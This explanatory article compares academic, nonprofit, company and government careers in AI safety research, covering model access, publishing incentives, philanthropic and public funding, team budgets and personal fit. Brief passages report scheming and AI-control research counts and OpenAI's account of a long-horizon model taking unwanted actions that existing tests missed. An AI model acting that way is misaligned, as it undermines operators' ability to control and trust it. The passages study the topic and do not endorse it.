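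METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts model access and usage credits from the companies it tests. A METR staff member commenting on the access post said the organisation was not very adversarial towards companies day to day and left many of its options unused. Another commenter thought evaluators shouldn't avoid complaining about poor access just to spare companies more requests. An academic working on open models has no company access to lose but must still persuade reviewers.

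### Do publication rewards make academic work better or worse?

Critics say the need to publish pushes academics towards small, measurable problems on current systems. A commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety* added that researchers may optimise a convenient subproblem without ever trying to understand the core difficulty. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* raises a related worry that a 99.9% success rate, which would be excellent in most of AI, might not be enough for alignment because the remaining 0.1% might contain the catastrophe. Rewards for novelty and speed favour improving the average case, which is the wrong target if one failure could be permanent.

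The forum post's author defended papers because they force researchers to offer concrete solutions to concrete problems. The author accepted that some researchers would chase the measure instead of the goal, but thought this better than the field's existing inability to measure much progress. Steven, the commenter who preferred funding specific projects to endowing chairs, doubted that academics do especially well even on well-defined problems. His example was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a model's internal computations piece by piece. He thought a disproportionate share of the progress had come from Chris Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic. The reply was that academics had produced SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for estimating which parts of an input drove a model's decision. That is true, but it doesn't answer Steven's point about understanding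 the model's inner workings.

Krueger gave a fuller defence of academic standards in 2022. He agreed that academia has incentives to work on less relevant topics. But he thought researchers could bring ideas from outside the academic mainstream into universities if they treated them rigorously. He thought the resulting work would be much more valuable, because machine learning researchers could build on it and the people doing it could more easily tell whether they were making progress. He also thought the alternatives had bad incentives. Companies are rewarded for building things whether or not it is wise, and he had heard that trends and celebrity play an outsized role on online forums without firm standards.

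One commenter often heard that a certain topic was unpublishable, but rarely found this to be true. Authors did have to work harder to explain the idea and justify its claims, which the commenter considered valuable anyway. The commenter still thought that computer science was too dismissive of speculative work, and that machine learning put too much emphasis on new algorithms and too little on careful tests of existing systems.

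Another participant replied that demanding rigour leads directly to dismissing speculation. People can see the progress made in rigorous fields, but not the ideas that researchers dropped because they couldn't yet make them precise. The participant suggested asking for clarity instead, or requiring only half of a researcher's publications to be rigorous. Krueger thought clarity was often impossible without formal definitions or well-described experiments. As an example, he thought safety writers had based arguments on the unstated assumption that AIs will be "rational agents".

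The commenter who had found most ideas publishable made a sensible distinction between new and established ideas. A new idea can be rough, because its author mainly needs to learn whether it is promising. Once a large literature exists and people keep misunderstanding each other, somebody has to formalise the terms or run the experiments. This would make universities most useful for developing ideas that are already in circulation. But publishing "with more work" takes time, and a student who spends a year making an idea acceptable may end up with a narrower one.

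Peer review also exposes fewer errors than its defenders might hope. *Epistemic Norms* reports a pilot check of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. Nine discussed their limitations properly. With so few papers, the true rate of independent checking could be as high as about 28%, and one person classified all the papers. Still, reviewers normally judge the written paper without repeating the work, so a paper can pass review without anyone independently testing its claims.

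### Common and rare topics at the conferences

The study of conference papers also gives some idea of which topics suit academic publishing. It assigned each of its 2,328 safety papers to one of 17 topics, some of which are shown here.

| Topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems that outperform their supervisors) | 164 | 7.0% |
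| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 | 2.4% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% |
| Agent foundations (the theory of what a goal-directed system is) | 27 | 1.2% |
| Control | 9 | 0.4% |
| Model organisms (models deliberately given a flaw for study) | 5 | 0.2% |

The pattern fits the criticism about measurable problems reasonably well. A student can do interpretability research on a small open model and plot the results, whereas research on agent foundations may go years without producing an experiment or a finished theorem. Access probably matters too, because it is much easier to study whether the most capable systems scheme if researchers can see their raw reasoning and use a version without safeguards.

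A topic can be rare at these conferences without being neglected, though. The study leaves out reports and blog posts, so it misses work such as METR's tests for dangerous capabilities, which METR publishes on its website. It also assigns each paper only one topic, so a paper that uses interpretability to detect deception might be counted under either heading. Work on scheming was almost absent in the early years and has grown since, but a total going back to 2019 doesn't show that growth. Some problems also need more papers than others, and nobody knows whether 34 good papers on scheming would be too few. Someone choosing a topic should look at the safety organisations' reports before concluding that nobody is working on it.

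### Four results from 2026

Four recent pieces of work show how these resources affect what researchers can find. They are examples and not necessarily the most important results.

A team from the universities of Toronto and McGill led the first study, *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026). The team surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about research on human subjects, such as experiments on how people react to AI systems. Respondents agreed that such research produces valuable evidence, but technical researchers tended to value it less. The main obstacles were a lack of time, funding and participants. The team needed expertise in surveys and interviews and a way to reach the right people, which was mainly a conference's list of attendees. They didn't need secret models or much computing power. The interviewees had volunteered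 and were probably already interested in such research. The study bears on superintelligence only indirectly, by showing which kinds of evidence the field tends to overlook.

SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 over eight days in April 2026. It reported that the model scored higher than any of the human experts on fixed tests of expert knowledge in biology and biosecurity. The model also did well on tasks where it had to act on its own, but those results were less conclusive. OpenAI supplied the versions and switched off the filter on biological content. With the filter on, SecureBio might have measured the filter instead of the model. Eight days were enough because SecureBio had already built the tests.

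In the mixed case, a nonprofit reviewed a company's work. Anthropic wrote a report on the risks from its models, based partly on a survey about their use, and gave METR non-public material so that it could review the section on AI research and development. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Its criticisms included the survey's sample size and the framing of the questions. The review depended on both Anthropic's openness and METR's willingness to publish an unfavourable verdict, but the two organisations worked as separate teams. METR collaborated more closely with companies in the pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important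 to its conclusions.

OpenAI let some of its staff use an unreleased model built to work on tasks for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, and that it failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. An outside group with a week and a fixed set of tests could easily have missed these failures too, because they appeared in ordinary use. A university could look for similar failures in an open model, but only the developer could have found these before release, and readers have to rely on its account of them.

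## How does funding limit each choice?

Philanthropic money for AI safety has more than tripled in a year, and the largest funder now reports more promising projects than people to work on them. Universities have gained less from this growth, partly because a professor can't easily spend more than about $1 million a year. But a university can offer a salary that doesn't depend on a handful of donors, which most nonprofits can't.

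### Who pays, and what they can ask for

A frontier AI company pays its safety researchers out of revenue and investors' money. It can choose their topics, decide what they publish and end their contracts. *The case for independent AI safety funding* argues that companies also have an incentive to prefer safety measures that improve their finances. For example, a company gains directly from a method that makes its chatbot more reliable, but not from evidence that it should delay its next model.

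Nonprofits mostly pay salaries from foundation grants that last a few years. A funder has the most power before it approves a grant and when the grant comes up for renewal. It can ask an applicant to expand one project, shrink another or accept a shorter grant. Having several funders gives an organisation some protection. The research nonprofit FAR.AI secured commitments of more than $30 million in 2025 from funders including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

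A university pays its professors and expects teaching, administration and publications in return. Once professors have tenure (a permanent post), the university has little say over what they research. But their salary doesn't cover students, research staff or computing, so most professors who run a group apply for outside grants and have to propose work the funder wants.

Doctoral students live on a fellowship, teaching pay or their supervisor's grant. A fellowship gives them the most freedom, while a supervisor's grant usually limits them to the work it covers. As Krueger acknowledged, the freedom he saw in academia in 2022 therefore depends partly on how well funded the supervisor is.

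### The philanthropic funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest funder. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

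The table uses Coefficient's own figures and, for the other funders, estimates from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving money.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
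| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

Many of the 2026 figures are guesses. For Longview, the bulletin's compiler doubled the increase in its published total over the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced $130 million in grants, and the rest of its figure is a projection. Some money may also be counted twice, because funders give to each other.

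Outside estimates can also miss a lot of funding. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimated Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding for 2024 at $63.6 million, but the organisation now puts the figure at $168 million. Different definitions and unpublished grants may each explain part of the gap.

Of these funders, Schmidt Sciences focuses most clearly on academic research, but it is also one of the smallest. Its wider AI programme is more about speeding up AI and making it useful than about safety.

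### How few people the money comes from

Coefficient supplied about 72% of the money in 2025 and will supply about 56% in 2026, according to the table's figures. Its share is falling because other funders are growing even faster, but it still gives more than all of them combined. Most of its money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz's fortune at $11 billion, with about another $10 billion in the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient has been looking for other donors. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the money it directed from them more than doubled in 2025, to over $200 million across all its causes.

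The acknowledgments in conference papers are even more one-sided. In one count of safety papers at the three big machine learning conferences, 120 credited Open Philanthropy. The next philanthropic funders were the Long-Term Future Fund, with 10, and the Future of Life Institute, with 8. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* reports that about half of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came from Open Philanthropy, so even those 10 papers are weak evidence of independent funding.

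Still, 120 papers are only about 5% of the roughly 2,300 the researchers searched. Most safety research at these conferences has no visible grant from a safety philanthropist and presumably relies on university salaries, public grants and company budgets. The concentration of funding is therefore mainly a problem for nonprofits. If Coefficient turns down an unusual approach, a nonprofit has few other funders to ask, whereas a professor with a permanent post can keep working on it, though perhaps without students.

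### Government and company grants

The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. In February 2026 it made its first awards, worth some £27 million, to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The average award was about £450,000. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million and come with computing resources, which suits university groups. The first round was still small compared with private funding, since Coefficient committed roughly ten times as much in August alone. The institute's earlier programme on risks to infrastructure and other social systems gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*.

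The Alignment Project is a UK government fund, but only part of its money is public. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* lists Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the fund's backers, alongside UKRI, the UK's main public research funder. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI also contributed and said this would not influence which projects the fund chose. An academic who wants to avoid company money altogether would have to turn down a grant from the fund.

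Several AI companies have also announced a $10 million AI Safety Fund for outside research through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on the labour market. A labour economist may therefore find more company funding than an alignment theorist, although research on jobs may have little bearing on superintelligence.

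Funding from national research councils is harder to compare because the councils rarely separate AI safety from the rest of computer science. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* roughly estimates that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) contributed $5 million, but leaves academia to be considered separately.

The cut most likely to affect American universities is to overhead, the money a funder adds for buildings, administration and other shared costs. Some universities have negotiated rates above 60% with the federal government, according to *Capped Costs, Increasing Pressures* (2025), a brief from the NEA, a US teachers' union. In May 2025 the NSF announced a 15% cap on overhead for new grants to universities, according to *New NSF Indirect Cost Rate Policy for Institutions of Higher Education* (2025), a notice from USC to its researchers. On $100,000 of research costs,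 a university with a 60% rate would receive $15,000 for overhead instead of $60,000. Opponents challenged such caps in court, so a university could not be sure which rate it would get.

Philanthropists often pay even less overhead. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits what it pays universities for overhead to 10% of direct costs. The university still has to pay for things like heating, and Harvard FAS's *Indirect Costs* explains that when a funder doesn't pay the full overhead, the faculty takes the difference from its other priorities. A university that accepts a safety grant therefore spends some of its own money on the work. If public funders pay less overhead too, universities will have less money to cover the difference and may become choosier about grants from foundations.

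### What a team of six costs

Pay differs a lot between the workplaces. According to 80,000 Hours, the median software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area earned $222,000 in 2020. It says safety nonprofits pay competitive wages and guesses that universities pay less. For a large American city in 2026, rough salary assumptions are $35,000 to $55,000 for a doctoral student, $65,000 to $95,000 for a postdoctoral researcher, $130,000 to $220,000 for a junior computer science professor and $150,000 to $350,000 for a nonprofit researcher.

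Company pay can be much higher because it includes shares. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme and have pledged stock worth an estimated $23 billion. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, so the average pledge is nearly $9 million per participant, although early employees probably pledged most of the stock.

The budget below compares a university group with a nonprofit team. The university group has a professor on $180,000, a postdoctoral researcher on $80,000 and four doctoral students on $45,000 each. The nonprofit pays each of its six people $222,000, the 2020 median for engineers, which is probably low by now. Benefits add 25% to full salaries, tuition costs $25,000 per student, and both teams spend the same on computing and travel. All of these are assumptions except the $222,000 and Coefficient's 10% overhead.

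| Yearly cost | University group | Nonprofit team |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries and stipends | $440,000 | $1,332,000 |
| Benefits | $65,000 | $333,000 |
| Tuition | $100,000 | $0 |
| Computing | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Travel and equipment | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Overhead, or rent and administration | $52,000 | $200,000 |
| **Total** | **$797,000** | **$2,005,000** |
| Paid by the university | $225,000 | $0 |
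| Paid by grants | $572,000 | $2,005,000 |

The nonprofit costs its funders about three and a half times as much as the university group. The teams are not equally productive, though, since doctoral students take courses and are still learning, and professors teach. If the professor and each student count as half a full-time researcher, the university group has 3.5 researchers and costs funders about $163,000 per researcher, compared with $334,000 at the nonprofit. A funder who cares only about the next year's research should still prefer the nonprofit if its researchers are more than twice as useful, which is possible if they are more experienced or more focused on the problem. But the university will also have trained four people, a benefit these figures don't include.

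### Krueger's million dollars, four years later

In 2022 Krueger wrote that he expected to spend about $1 million a year as a faculty member at Cambridge. Funding was so plentiful at the time that he thought it worth considering how to spend $10 million or more, which made him reconsider academia. Money had not limited his work, and he didn't expect it to soon. His main complaint was a rule against supervising more than eight doctoral students at once.

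That rule largely explains the $1 million. If the university group above had eight students instead of four, and spent twice as much on computing and travel, its grants would come to about $1.03 million. To spend much more, a professor would need to hire professional staff or buy a lot more computing power, and would then be running something close to a nonprofit inside a university.

The gap has widened since then. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control, is due to receive more than $70 million from Coefficient over two years, or more than $35 million a year. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, has a three-year renewal worth $68 million. Someone who can lead a large organisation today might compare $1 million with more than $30 million, rather than with the $10 million Krueger used.

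Few people can run an organisation of that size, and spending 30 times as much doesn't mean achieving 30 times as much. Most researchers are choosing between working in someone else's large organisation and running a small group of their own.

Some academics avoid the limit by founding an institute. Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. His Mathematical AI Safety Institute aimed to hire 10–30 mathematicians by January 2027 and grow to 30–100 by that September, according to *Open Thread 451* on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The grant comes to between $333,000 and $1 million per initial recruit, though it may have to cover other costs.

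A less drastic option is a university post without tenure. Krueger noted that at Cambridge someone in such a post could supervise students and lead a group without having to teach. He saw lower prestige and less job security as the drawbacks, and thought reliable outside funding would help with job security.

### Does a university salary add money to the problem?

Working in academia can bring additional money to AI risk research, which is an argument for it regardless of the quality of academic research. When a university pays a professor who works on AI risk, the money comes from tuition, taxes or an endowment, and would otherwise probably have gone to another subject. A nonprofit salary usually comes from donors who already want to reduce AI risk and could fund another safety project instead.

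Suppose, as in the earlier example, that Ana would produce 100 units of useful research at a nonprofit and 40 at a university, and that her nonprofit salary could otherwise pay for a project worth 70 units. Ignore who would replace her. If hiring her means the other project gets no money, she adds only 30 units at the nonprofit, and the university is the better choice. If the funder can afford both, she adds the full 100. The university is therefore better only when money is so tight that hiring her has more than about an 86% chance of stopping the other project. That threshold would be lower if the two jobs were closer in value.

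It also applies only to the part of the cost that the university pays. In the budget above, that is $225,000 out of $797,000, or 28%, if Coefficient covers the rest. The true share is somewhat higher because the university also absorbs unpaid overhead. A group funded by NSF grants brings in much more new money than one funded by philanthropy. The Berkeley centre is at least partly funded by philanthropy, since Open Philanthropy gave it another $11 million over five years in 2021.

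Company salaries are new money in the same sense. OpenAI's payroll doesn't reduce what Coefficient can give to nonprofits, so someone who accepts the argument also has a reason to prefer companies to nonprofits. The objection to company jobs has to be about what the company asks of its employees in return.

### If people are scarcer than money

Money looked fairly tight in 2025. thezvi (2025), who helped choose the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, reported in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that the round had even more high-quality applications than the year before, and that many applicants were outgrowing what the fund could support. A year later, Coefficient Giving wrote that there were more promising projects than people to work on them. It encourages its grantees to raise salaries, and its Project Tailwind offers founders up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million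 to build an organisation.

A funder that is trying to recruit people has a reason to emphasise the shortage of them, but this one also presses its grantees to ask for more money, which an organisation that was running out wouldn't usually do. If a strong researcher has an offer from a well-funded nonprofit, their salary there probably takes little money from other work, and the argument that a university job would bring in additional money is weak. Their skills are scarcer than the money, so they should mostly go where they would do the best work.

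Coefficient also expects to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones, and says its staff's time is the main limit on its growth. This probably favours big applicants, because a grantmaker who spends a week on a professor's $500,000 proposal can't spend that week on a $20 million one.

*A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* argues that early researchers outside institutions depend on small funds such as the Long-Term Future Fund, because most major funders have minimum grant sizes. The fund gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, but the funder bulletin puts its total giving at only about $3 million a year and warns of delays. Organisations can also run out of money, as Arkose did, a nonprofit that tried to draw machine learning experts into safety work. For someone without a track record, a funded doctoral place may be the only offer that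 covers several years.

### Money that depends on AI companies

Much more money may become available. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, projected that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Only part of that would go to AI safety, but 5% would be $2 billion a year, more than all the funders in the table expect to give in 2026.

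Anthropic went public in November 2026. It had put shares worth about $74 billion into a fund for public benefit, which has no timetable for giving them away. Its founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price, but the company's filing describes these pledges as voluntary and revocable. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reported that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and that charities working on global health and animal welfare are hoping for the money too.

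This would leave safety nonprofits dependent on the value of the companies they examine. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked a handful of people in the field how likely those companies' value or revenue was to fall drastically, say by 80%, within two years. One thought the chance was "not that low" and passed on an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, are also heavily invested in AI, so several apparently separate funders could have less to give at the same time.

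One respondent wondered whether losing funding would matter much if AI stalled, since the funding might then be worth far less. That may be right for the field as a whole, but it wouldn't help a researcher whose two-year grant had just ended. A tenured professor would probably keep their salary and the freedom to continue. However, another respondent had heard Anthropic employees say that an AI slump would bring down the whole economy, which would hurt universities too.

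## Which people fit which kind of workplace?

Access and money may matter less than whether a person is good at the job. Richard Ngo, then a governance researcher at OpenAI, argues in *AGI safety career advice* (2023) that the gap between a great fit and a mediocre one outweighs the other differences between most pairs of safety jobs. This is his opinion, and he offers no data, but it is plausible. Ana, the applicant in the earlier example, would produce 100 units at a nonprofit and 40 at a university. If she did her best thinking alone and hated writing code to someone else's plan, she could easily produce 40 at the nonprofit and 100 at the university instead.

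### The working week

Most technical jobs at safety organisations involve experiments on current models. A research contributor writes code for most of the week, perhaps building a test for some dangerous behaviour and then fixing it when it turns out to measure something else. Research leads write less code. They manage people and choose projects, so they need research taste, which *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (Rogers-Smith, 2022) defines as the ability to judge whether a question is worth pursuing. Some software engineers on these teams don't need to know machine learning, because their job is to tidy up code or run models too big for one processor.

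Theorists prove theorems and build mathematical frameworks. They often reason about systems that don't exist yet, so they can rarely check their ideas by experiment. The work suits someone with a very strong mathematical background who can tolerate months of not knowing whether an idea is any good. Safety organisations have few jobs for theorists, and 80,000 Hours thinks most junior theory positions are probably at universities, such as doctoral places.

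Professors lead research too, but they also teach, mentor students and apply for the grants that pay for their group. Doctoral students in the same group, by contrast, work alone for long stretches with little feedback. Some people thrive on this and others find it extremely difficult.

A senior post in a government institute involves a wider mix of people and subjects, so it would probably not suit someone who wants to spend a year on one proof. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving (2026) describes his two years as research director and then chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute. At first, about 80% of his technical advice concerned safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By the end, about 20% was on alignment, and the rest covered most of the institute's research teams. In his first few days, he also helped word the Seoul Commitments, a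 set of safety promises by AI companies.

The table compares the main research jobs, mostly following Rogers-Smith.

| Job | Most of the week | What matters most | Doctorate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research contributor | Coding and experiments on a team project | Strong programming | No |
| Research lead (experiments) | Choosing projects and leading people | Research taste, knowledge of machine learning and alignment | Usually |
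| Research lead (theory) | Proofs, frameworks and writing | Careful reasoning, research taste | Helpful |
| Professor | Research, supervision, teaching and grants | Research taste, knowledge of AI, communication | Yes |

### Where the career guides disagree

Ngo, Rogers-Smith and 80,000 Hours all tell readers to choose mainly by personal fit. They also agree that a beginner needs a good mentor, but differ on how much the mentor's subject matters. Rogers-Smith tells students who want research experience not to worry about whether a project helps with alignment, because supervisors give more feedback on topics that interest them. Ngo also thinks the best mentor may work outside alignment, but he wants doctoral students to check that a supervisor would be excited about relevant work. These views are fairly easy to reconcile, since a summer project on the wrong subject wastes much less time than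 a doctorate.

The disagreement about conceptual work is more serious. Ngo tells junior researchers to assume that such work is useless until someone turns it into code or theorems, and that they will have to do this themselves. 80,000 Hours is more encouraging, suggesting that someone interested in theory could spend 10 to 100 hours reading about a topic and the same amount of time trying to come up with new ideas. If Ngo is right, a student who enjoys arguing about future AI but dislikes both programming and mathematics fits neither technical path, and might do better in philosophy or governance.

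Sources give different impressions of how long preparation takes. Ngo says physicists and mathematicians who can code need only first-year university mathematics to start research on deep learning, the method behind current AI models. 80,000 Hours warns that some people will need several years, although it has seen exceptional people switch from other quantitative fields in under a year. Rogers-Smith says academia is generally a poor place to learn the engineering, because few of a student's peers are excellent engineers and the supervisor probably won't spend much time teaching it.

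Parts of all three guides are out of date, though their advice about temperament has aged better than their lists of promising topics. Two repeat a rough test from Google DeepMind, whether an applicant could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. AI tools now write much of that kind of code, so the number of hours means less than it did. Ngo wrote that little had been published on how to measure whether models are dangerous, but METR and the UK institute now measure this routinely. He also recommended mechanistic interpretability as a way for beginners to learn, but Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its work on it, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

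Ngo's advice on governance is the most useful for people in neighbouring fields. He lists about two dozen subjects that he wishes had an expert who could apply them to advanced AI, including how the US government audits technology companies and how to detect unauthorised copies of a model running in a data centre. He thinks a beginner could very plausibly advance knowledge of one of these within six months. A legal scholar or security researcher would already know much of the background. He also thinks few people in the safety community know how to get things done inside a large organisation, so an experienced manager with no research record might fit well at a company.

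### Getting in

Applications to the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program (MATS) have grown about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer reports that the programme's admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's, which is around 4%. Some of the safety papers in the conference study came from the programme, so at least some participants produce research that mainstream reviewers accept.

Many applicants fail even though Coefficient Giving says it has more promising projects than people to work on them, probably because the shortage is of experienced people. 80,000 Hours attributes the difficulty of getting a job to a lack of managers, and Ngo says a lack of mentors is what holds alignment research back. A team can't use more beginners if nobody has time to supervise them. When Irving announced that he was leaving the UK institute, he appealed for experienced research directors to replace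 him. A professor who has run a research group for ten years may therefore be harder for a safety organisation to find than a brilliant graduate, even if the professor has never worked on alignment.

Experienced programmers are also in a good position. Rogers-Smith quotes Anthropic's view that long practice at writing code is the hard part and that machine learning is "the easy bit, we can teach that". Applicants don't always have to wait for a vacancy. A friend of Ngo's held jobs at four leading alignment organisations, and none of those jobs existed until she suggested that they hire someone with her skills.

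Whether a doctorate is necessary depends on the role. In 2022 Google DeepMind required one for research scientists but not for research engineers. Other organisations had no formal rule, but most of their project leads had a doctorate. Rogers-Smith could name ten people without one who were leading research and clearly deserved funding, although he thought several of them might do much better work in five years if they got one. 80,000 Hours sees the main benefit of a doctorate as practice in setting and carrying out one's own research agenda. It also says that contributors can become leads without one, and that the distinction between the two roles is becoming less clear at some large companies.

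A doctorate takes four to six years, which is a bigger drawback for someone who expects superintelligence soon, and places are hard to get. To have a decent chance at a top-20 machine learning programme, an applicant needs roughly one workshop paper as first author and one major conference paper as third author. Many people spend a year or two as a research assistant to reach that level.

Tenure-track posts, the junior professorships that can lead to a permanent job, are scarcer still. Suppose a professor supervises eight students at a time, the limit Krueger complained about at Cambridge, and each student takes five years. The professor will train 48 people over a 30-year career. If the field stays the same size, only one of them can take over the professor's post, and even if the number of posts triples, only three can get one. The odds are better for those who actually apply, because many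 computer scientists prefer industry. But a student who would only be happy as a professor is taking a large risk, while one who would also enjoy working at a nonprofit or a company has plenty of alternatives.

### Colleagues who share the worry

A person can have the right skills and still fit badly into a group. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping communities have merged into one, with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The ideas that unite it include effective altruism, which tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. They studied how the community spreads these ideas through web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. Career guides such as those above therefore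 help to recruit people into the community as well as describe it.

In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that many members of the AI safety community had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some had come from philosophy and physics. She said they had read the same few books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and felt such urgency that they built on each other's forum posts very quickly, without peer review.

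Ahmed is an open critic of the field. She regards the public release of ChatGPT as a marketing stunt and thinks institutions fell for hype about AI. Her team also began its search for AI safety workers by looking at the grants of the FTX Future Fund, a short-lived funder with close ties to effective altruism. This was likely to lead them to the most closely connected people and away from, say, a robustness researcher with no interest in the movement.

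Other evidence supports her description of the social ties, though. Transformer, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, reports that almost any safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area has close friends, colleagues or partners in the same office or at a frontier AI company. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently recruited for a new team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. This helps people already in the network and puts everyone else at a disadvantage. These ties could also make it awkward for a researcher to publish bad news about a company where their partner works. Transformer also warns that people who live and work so closely together may mistake groupthink for truth, and that a few ideas can come to dominate the field's priorities.

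*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) summarises a complaint from critics in AI ethics, the study of present harms such as biased software. They say that alignment researchers are mostly highly educated white men from fairly affluent, secular backgrounds, and that this leaves them with blind spots about society.

But people who share a background can still disagree about a great deal. People in the field seem to agree that the problem is serious but disagree about most of what follows. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts about how human-level AI might arrive and what could go wrong. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer met more opposition to the standard views than expected. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common each view is, and everyone interviewed had already chosen to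 work on AI safety. 80,000 Hours warns newcomers that whatever they work on, some colleagues will think it useless.

That basic agreement helps because nobody has to keep justifying the subject. Irving calls the UK institute his favourite job so far, partly because it was the first organisation he had worked for where everyone took AI seriously and was trying to make the world better. But he blames "a dose of groupthink" for the narrow range of strategies that company safety teams pursue. He seems to want colleagues who agree that the problem is important but still argue about how to solve it.

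AI safety researchers in university departments used to work mostly among sceptics. Krueger, now a professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had written off alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. She now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science, so a new professor is much less likely to be the only person in the department who cares about it. Someone who enjoys defending an idea to sceptics may still do better work at a university than among people who already accept it.

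### The institute that Oxford closed

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute had like-minded colleagues but a poor relationship with their university. The institute belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

In his final report on the institute, Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". The researchers wanted to move quickly, but the faculty had rigid rules and made decisions slowly. One administrator counted 308 emails about getting a small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Sandberg also thought the institute was partly at fault for putting too little effort into university politics and into building a lasting relationship with the faculty.

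Oxford said that it regularly considered how best to structure its research and that this had led it to close the institute. It praised the institute's contribution to an emerging field and expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work. It did not explain the freeze. The only detailed account is Sandberg's, and it gives the institute's side, since he had worked there for most of its existence.

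The institute depended on a faculty that could stop it from hiring. Neither account suggests that it ran out of money or ideas, but a group on fixed-term contracts shrinks quickly once it can't replace the people who leave. An ordinary tenured professor is much safer, because the post doesn't disappear when a faculty loses interest in the subject. Before joining a university institute, it helps to find out who approves its appointments and how long a grant takes to reach it.

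### Moving back

Researchers can usually leave a university more easily than they can return. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) traced AI researchers' careers through the employers named on their papers from 2000 to 2020. Of the 60,701 people it could follow for at least five years, about 89% stayed in academia, 3% were always in industry and 8% moved from academia to industry. A "non-trivial number" went from industry to academia, but industry gained more people than it lost. The study did not count how many of the 8% later came back.

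Researchers who left academia for industry tended to do so early in their careers and had more citations than those who stayed. Their citations rose at first after the move, but this advantage shrank the longer they spent in industry. That could hurt someone who later applies for a university post and has to show a strong recent record. Researchers who join a company and stop publishing drop out of the data. The data also cover AI research in general and end in 2020, before most of the growth in safety jobs.

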